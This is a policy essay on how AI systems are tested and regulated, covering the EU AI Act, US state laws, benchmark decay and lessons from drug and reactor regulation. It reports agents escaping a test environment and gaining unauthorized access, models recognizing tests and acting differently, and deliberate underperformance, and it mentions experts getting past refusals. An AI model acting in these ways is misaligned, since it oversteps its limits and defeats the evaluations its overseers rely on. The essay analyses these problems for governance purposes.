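By October 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says the standard "changes everything". It covers quality management, including how a company assigns responsibility, controls a system's development and keeps records. Following it would not necessarily tell a company whether its recruitment software picks the right people.

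Standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are still in development. The Commission asked for them to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". For accuracy, it wants the standards to require each company to select, declare and validate a measure.

The choice of measure can determine how well an AI system scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. Software that rejects all 1,000 is right about 900 of them, so it is 90 per cent accurate but useless. If a company instead declared the share of suitable applicants its software finds, the figure would be zero. The planned standards may narrow the choice of measure for particular uses, but only where the drafters consider that justified.

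The process for writing EU AI standards has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make it more open in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few tests of dangerous capabilities are standardized, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anybody to write standards for these models.

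It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, a company goes through roughly these steps:

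1. It works out how the model could lead to the harm and collects relevant evidence, such as past incidents.
2. It tests the model. The code's examples include sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, and trials that measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.
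4. It compares the estimate with limits it set in advance, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and relevant to real use. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do and guard against it deliberately doing badly. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for an evaluator and failed to find one.

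But the code does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Two companies could follow it conscientiously, use different tests and limits, and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Developers can rely on the code to show compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

Other parts of the code concern how a company organizes itself. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of the code's commitments, which requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk and give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power.

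### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

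The EU AI Office's power to test a model means it does not have to accept a company's own results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can use this power when a company has supplied insufficient information, or when the office's panel of scientists raises an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

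The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Some of the AI Office's requests concerned real incidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.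 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. The Act's duties concern models that companies place on the European market, and a model still in a laboratory test may not count as one, even if the test itself causes harm, as it did in the OpenAI case.

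A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, its only publicly known action was still to ask questions. Its follow-up requests were about the number of incidents, the effects in Europe, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarizes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' statements about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

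### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

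The company must then follow its own framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not name a test or set a minimum standard for one, so a company with weak tests can comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

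New York legislators passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one that became law. It would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The testing requirement would have addressed the objection that AI lacks reliable test methods more directly than anything in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. From January 2027, developers must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

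The federal government has been hostile to state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The bill Zoe Lofgren backed for a federal measurement centre takes a different approach from the states.

| Law | When it applies | What developers must test | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and other risks, with details left to standards | Technical records for regulators, instructions for customers |
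| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, by methods the company chooses | Risk reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | The framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | The framework and safety incidents |

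### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug report and the program's code, then writes a repair, which automated tests check. Programmers screened all 500 problems in 2024 to make sure they were fair.

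In February 2026 OpenAI, which had organized the screening, said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. On these problems a good repair might fail, while a model that had memorized the original programmers' repair could still pass. Among the best models, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

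Companies mostly used this benchmark to show how useful their models were. Similar faults would be more serious in a safety evaluation, where a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Replacing a benchmark also prevents regulators from directly comparing scores on the new test with scores on the old one.

### Models that recognize a test

AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, so Gemini's score probably understates what current models can do.

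A safety test is less reliable if the model recognizes it and behaves differently as a result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of being tested itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations the model does not identify as tests.

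According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team could not reliably identify those models. Further training on a single correct example restored a model's hidden ability, but it also improved some of the models that had not been trained to underperform,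 so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

### Measuring what a model can do

Testers have made the clearest progress with capabilities they can observe directly, such as hacking. The UK institute builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack, giving each the same amount of computation. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8. The institute also publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, so other laboratories can run many of the same kinds of test in the same way.

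The institute has also measured safeguards. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it timed how long its experts needed to get past a model's refusals to help with biological weapons. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Misuse has become harder, but it is still possible, since the experts eventually broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

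A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. In the 32-step attack, giving models ten times as much computation improved their results by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. A tester using little computation would have underestimated the models. Better instructions, more software tools or further training can also reveal abilities that the first test missed.

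Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds, on average, in one attempt out of 50. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98<sup>10</sup>) and might report that the model lacks the capability. A criminal who makes 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

Even a correct finding that AI models lack a capability soon goes out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a criminal could make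 200 attempts for about $34,000.

This result is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, because the institute had not planted any weakness for the models to find. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as a "Critical" cyber risk. The result cannot be used to estimate how often criminals will use the models successfully, because that would depend on the defenders, the safeguards and the criminals.

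### What outside evaluators can see

A company knows much more about its models than any outsider, and decides how much to share unless a regulator can compel disclosure. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluation organization, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

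METR's access mattered, since METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check the most important evidence for METR's conclusion. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but it could show the evidence in confidence to a second evaluator or a regulator, who could then check METR's estimate without publishing the data.

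### Whether the laws have produced more testing

The best evidence that legal duties are increasing evaluation work comes from the EU. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the AI Office evaluate models for the risks in the Code of Practice. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. If this money and staff produced a new evaluation method, it could be traced to the AI Act, although neither guarantees one. The code's requirement for outside evaluators also gives companies a reason to pay for independent tests, and the AI Office has now asked developers about them.

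Most testing methods so far were developed without a legal requirement. When the UK institute opened in November 2023, no British law required developers to let it test their models, and Anthropic gave METR access to its data voluntarily. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Such a law can stop companies from abandoning their tests when competition grows, but it gives companies that already run them little reason to invent better ones.

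There are also signs of compliance on paper. The first European standard concerns management and records, and the American laws let companies choose their own tests. A dispute in February 2026 involved a legal duty that depended on something the company could not definitively measure. According to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cyber risk. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not. But OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and was relying on substitutes.

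The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so companies have had little legal pressure to develop tests for recruitment or credit software. By early December 2026, the AI Office had held the power to issue fines over general-purpose models for only four months.

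## What the historical cases imply for AI assessment

Approval regulation works for drugs partly because drugs meet the conditions it relies on. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list these conditions in *An FDA for AI?*: the regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it, measure the risks, and observe whether a company is developing a product and whether it has run a test. Carpenter and Ezell found that the most advanced AI models met these conditions poorly, but they did not regard this as an "impossibility result", because the conditions could change.

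### Drug approval's conditions, checked against AI

A drug's molecule is the same in every tablet, so results from thousands of patients all apply to one product. An AI model is less stable because anyone with a copy can train it further, and a company can connect it to new software tools or let it compute for longer. Each change can alter what the model can do, and nobody has settled how large a change must be before the model counts as a new product that needs new tests.

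Laws that select models by the computation used to train them can miss small but capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at programming and mathematics. It was one of a new type of model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question. California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year.

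The firms are easier to identify. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States that build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that built it, and may lack the knowledge and access to test it properly.

Measurable risk is the condition that AI meets least well. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, have standard ways to measure the damage, and can see it often enough in trials to calculate its probability. AI testers can now measure some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but they have no established indicator of how likely a catastrophe is. Carpenter and Ezell considered this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

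Outsiders also see less of AI testing than of drug testing. A drug company must tell the FDA about a trial before it begins, and hospitals, funders and statisticians usually know about it too. An AI company can run a test overnight and discard the result. Even drug regulators struggle to make companies finish their studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

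The development of large models is easier to detect, because training takes place in large data centres whose owners can see how much computing power a customer uses. But unlike an abandoned drug, which rarely hurts anyone, an AI model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the OpenAI agent did when it escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. A regulator that checks models only just before they go on sale would therefore miss some of the danger.

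The law created some of these conditions for drugs. "Investigational new drug" is a legal category, and the FDA could observe trials because its 1963 rules made companies submit their plans. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that AI development can likewise be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, Congress could make developers register a safety test before they run it and report the result, whatever it is.

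Legislation cannot directly create a measure of risk. Carpenter and Ezell describe drug trial standards as developing alongside regulation and partly outside it, in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research. The FDA's idea of testing in phases came in large part from the National Cancer Institute. The process was also slow. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over new drugs, and full approval regulation came 56 years later.

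### Where the comparison is weakest

AI models change much faster than the products in the older cases. NHTSA needed seven years from the car safety law to obtain a usable crash test dummy, but the dummy then remained useful for decades because human bodies and collisions stayed much the same. An AI test that took seven years to develop would arrive many model generations too late. Even a good test may be useful for only a year or two before models can pass it easily or its answers appear in their training data.

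The worst AI harms may also be rare or unprecedented, so reactors are a closer comparison than cars. Testers usually look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare *red-teaming*, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

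Unlike a crash dummy, an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 per cent of tests and never breaks it in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent, and running more tests will only make them more confident in that wrong figure. None of the six histories offers a remedy for this.

AI companies also have a larger share of the relevant expertise than drug companies did in 1962, when universities and public research bodies already knew how to run a good trial. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, acknowledges that the developers have much of the relevant technical knowledge. By the time Carnegie published it, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

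### Where AI is easier to test

Testers can copy a model exactly and return it to the same starting state as often as they like, which is impossible with patients or cars. One run of the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test typically costs $168. At that price, the 30,000 runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 would cost about $5 million, which a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford. Testing to the aviation target of one in a billion would still be unaffordable, at about $500 billion.

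The small number of rich developers also helps. The EPA had 62,000 existing chemicals to consider under the 1976 law, whereas an AI regulator could station staff inside every leading American company. Developers also have a continuing reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next application. AI companies depend even more on their next release.

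AI can also help build the tests. A capable model can write thousands of new tasks, mark the answers and act as an attacker, so researchers could replace benchmarks sooner when they stop being useful. But when one model marks another's answers, both may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did, particularly if the same company trained both models.

### Who should have to prove what

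The best historical argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is how differently two industries used the Ames test. Drug makers ran it routinely, while makers of industrial chemicals seldom submitted results from it.

Several proposals would now place this burden on AI developers. Geoffrey Hinton has called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft from the same week by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would require independent testing before anyone used or released such a system, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

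Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a milder proposal, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would be easier to satisfy, because a company could describe its precautions without showing that they worked.

The main drawback of a strict burden of proof is that a company may be unable to meet it, as with some new cosmetic ingredients in Europe, or may submit arguments instead of test results, as many European chemical companies did. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, lists creating reliable experiments among its five main challenges. Under the plan, a company would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would design an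 experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

The plan borrows this process mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration, citing the very low number of deaths in American commercial aviation. But for flight software, the FAA accepts evidence about how the software was developed instead of a measured failure rate. An AI regulator that copied the FAA could easily end up accepting the same substitute, without aviation's long record of carefully investigated accidents to suggest that it works.

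A strict burden of proof makes most sense where testers can already get reproducible results, as they increasingly can for models' ability to hack. Nobody can yet measure the risk of losing human control over a model well, so demanding proof of safety there would either stop all releases or encourage weak arguments. A regulator could instead require developers to explain what they had tested and what they could not test, and to take precautions that do not depend on knowing how large the risk is.

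The history of drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that strict rules would drive AI development abroad, as some people fear. Europe long had weaker standards for drug approval than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that Europe moved towards the American standards. But a foreign drug maker still needs American approval to sell to American patients, whereas a dangerous AI model developed abroad could harm Americans even if no one sold it in the United States.

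### A public owner for the reference tests

The crash test dummy is the best precedent for a public body that controls the official tests, because GM designed the dummy but the government took responsibility for its specification.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee wanted the federal government to have a role in testing AI for safety. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set the safety standards.

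The MONITOR Act and another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organizations to verify the companies' work. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Private auditors can start sooner than a new public laboratory, but those that depend on the developers for income have a reason to be lenient, as the first federal steamboat inspectors did.

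Publishing an official AI test can ruin it because companies can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, whereas a car cannot memorize a crash test. A public body could publish the procedure and scoring rules, keep the current questions secret, and release old questions so that outsiders could judge their quality. This would give up some of the openness that made the crash-test dummy trustworthy.

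*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that, within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards modeled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Six months may be enough to define the levels, but it is a short time to develop tests that reliably assign a model to one of them. After the Chrysler ruling, NHTSA needed eight months to specify a crash-test dummy, even though GM had already largely built it.

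### Interim rules and fixed dates for revision

Reactor regulators showed that the government can limit a danger before it can measure it, by keeping people at a distance and requiring several barriers. For AI, the best-known interim rule is the *if-then commitment*, which requires a company to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. An essay in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued during the debate over SB 1047 that the law should make companies adopt such commitments and keep them. It called writing particular commitments into law "premature", because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

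Keeping the area around a reactor empty protected people even if experts had misjudged the chance of an accident, but an if-then commitment does nothing when its test misses the capability it was meant to detect. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring safeguards unless the company can rule the capability out. The SAFE AI draft also contains provisions closer to the reactor rules. It would let CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, limit the computing power or other inputs that go into them, and require meaningful human oversight of development. CAISI could set such limits without knowing the probability of a disaster, but without that knowledge it might set them far too strictly or too loosely.

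Interim rules tend to become permanent, as parts of the reactor siting rule did after the Atomic Energy Commission declined General Electric's request for regular revision. A fixed revision date would make legislators or regulators defend an AI rule again or drop it. But companies could not plan far ahead, and lobbyists would get a regular opportunity to weaken the rule. A date also has little effect if the government keeps postponing it, as the EU did with its first cosmetics ban.

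The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise that their law would be "built to adapt as the technology changes" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regular updates can fix a rule that measures the wrong thing. If training computation becomes a steadily worse predictor of a model's abilities, setting a new limit every year will not solve the problem. Regulators would therefore need to be able to change what the rule measures as well as the limit.

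### Outside access, and disclosure before approval

Independent scientists found many of the faults in the older methods, as Harold Lewis's panel did with the Reactor Safety Study. AI researchers cannot do similar work if a company can refuse them access or cut them off after an unwelcome finding.

A right of access would have drawbacks for developers, who fear the theft of their models and the exposure of trade secrets. The November framework would give federal examiners full access to companies' models and facilities, but it would not give university researchers a right of access. Examiners can enforce a rule, but they are less likely than university researchers to question whether the official test measures the right thing. A regulator could let approved researchers work in a secure facility and publish their conclusions after a short check for dangerous details, without letting the company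 veto publication.

The history of drug law also supports starting with disclosure. The 1938 law required companies to show the government their safety evidence, and Congress added the full approval requirement 24 years later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that similarly begin with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* defends this approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy, if the government can check what companies disclose. An early version of the FRONTIER Act based developers' duties on their size. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

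American chemicals law made companies report what they knew about their chemicals but did not make them run tests. An AI disclosure law with the same gap would reward companies that do not look for risks, so it needs to require a minimum set of tests.

Disclosure may also be too slow for AI. Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning has a serious flaw, because the worst harms might be hard to recover from. Federal policy is already moving faster than drug law did. In July 2026, Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government had nearly finished a voluntary system for evaluating models before release, and that it was unclear whether the system was really voluntary. By December, Hashim and colleagues had described the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's existing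 approach.

### A worked example: help for a novice

A law could require developers to show that a model does not materially help a novice cause mass harm without specifying how to test for this. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, had a similar gap. It defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it listed included the development or release of a biological weapon. The definition did not specify how much help is material or what the model's help should be compared with.

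The most direct test is a controlled trial, like those that drug companies run. A repeatable version would need at least the following:

1. **A definition of a novice.** Two laboratories that recruit different people, such as biology graduates and history graduates, could get opposite results from the same model.
2. **A safe substitute task.** Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers would choose harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Drug regulators do something comparable when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink.
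3. **A control group.** Chance would decide which volunteers could use the model and which had only the internet and textbooks. People who did not know the groups would mark the results.
4. **A fixed version of the model.** The protocol would specify the software tools, the computing time, the training volunteers receive in using the model, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Researchers would need one trial without safeguards to measure the capability and another to measure how well the safeguards hold.
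5. **A limit set in advance.** The regulator would decide how large an increase in the success rate counts as material.

Suppose 5 per cent of the volunteers succeed without the model, and the regulator treats a rise to 10 per cent as material. A company tests 20 people in each group. Even if the model doubles the success rate, a trial this small has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so the company could truthfully report no significant effect.

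The law should therefore build the burden of proof into the statistical test by requiring the company to rule out a material increase, which is much harder than failing to find one. If the model gives no help, the company would need about 235 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. At an assumed $5,000 per volunteer, the trial would cost about $2.4 million. A large developer could easily afford that, but recruiting and supervising 470 people could take months, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

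A regulator could use two kinds of test. A public laboratory would run a full trial of how much models help people, perhaps once a year, and give the same models a set of automated tasks. If the automated scores predicted the trial results, companies could use the automated tasks for each new release. The regulator would have to keep checking that the scores still predicted the results, because a new kind of model might help people in ways that the automated tasks missed. A second laboratory would also have to repeat the trial, in secure conditions if the details could help an attacker.

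Even a perfect trial would measure only how much the model helps with the substitute task. It could not show how many people will try to build a weapon, or how often success at harmless laboratory work leads to success at dangerous work. Legislators could avoid asking an unanswerable question by requiring a particular trial result, just as the car safety standard sets a maximum head injury score for the crash-test dummy. They would then have to admit that passing the trial does not prove the model is safe.

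### The case for waiting, and the reply

A bad official test can do more harm than no test, because people trust it. The reactor safety advisers feared this in 1960, and official air bag tests later passed cars whose air bags could kill a child. If the government approved an AI model after a test that the model had recognized as a test, customers might drop their own precautions and the developer might stop looking for problems. Researchers might also focus on the official test and neglect dangers it did not cover.

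*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) considers a proposal to make developers evaluate their internal models before using them to build new ones. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Without agreed measurements, these decisions would depend on officials' opinions and on the companies best able to influence them. Carpenter and Ezell, who are more open to regulation, also warn that imagining a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response. On this view, the government should fund better measurement, enforce existing laws, and wait to impose new safety duties until tests can support them.

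This is a strong argument against giving official approval based on weak tests, but a much less persuasive one against every new duty. Developers already use the same imperfect tests to decide whether to release their models, so waiting to regulate does not remove the risk of false assurance. It also leaves the results with the developers, who have the most to gain from a favourable reading. A law requiring companies to disclose their methods, failed tests and margins of error would make unjustified confidence easier to spot.

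Waiting to regulate drugs and industrial chemicals also did not reliably bring good methods into use. Casper and colleagues argue for laws that produce evidence. Their argument is strongest where a test is feasible but nobody is required to run it, as with the trial of novices. It is weaker for loss of control, where a legal duty might produce only paperwork for years.

Delay also does more harm when the technology moves quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until December 2028. If legislators waited for a settled test, those 18 months would be added to the time the science takes. They could shorten the delay by first passing the duties to register tests, report results and admit outside researchers. The regulator would gain the power to refuse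 approval because of a particular danger only once independent laboratories could reproduce the test for it.
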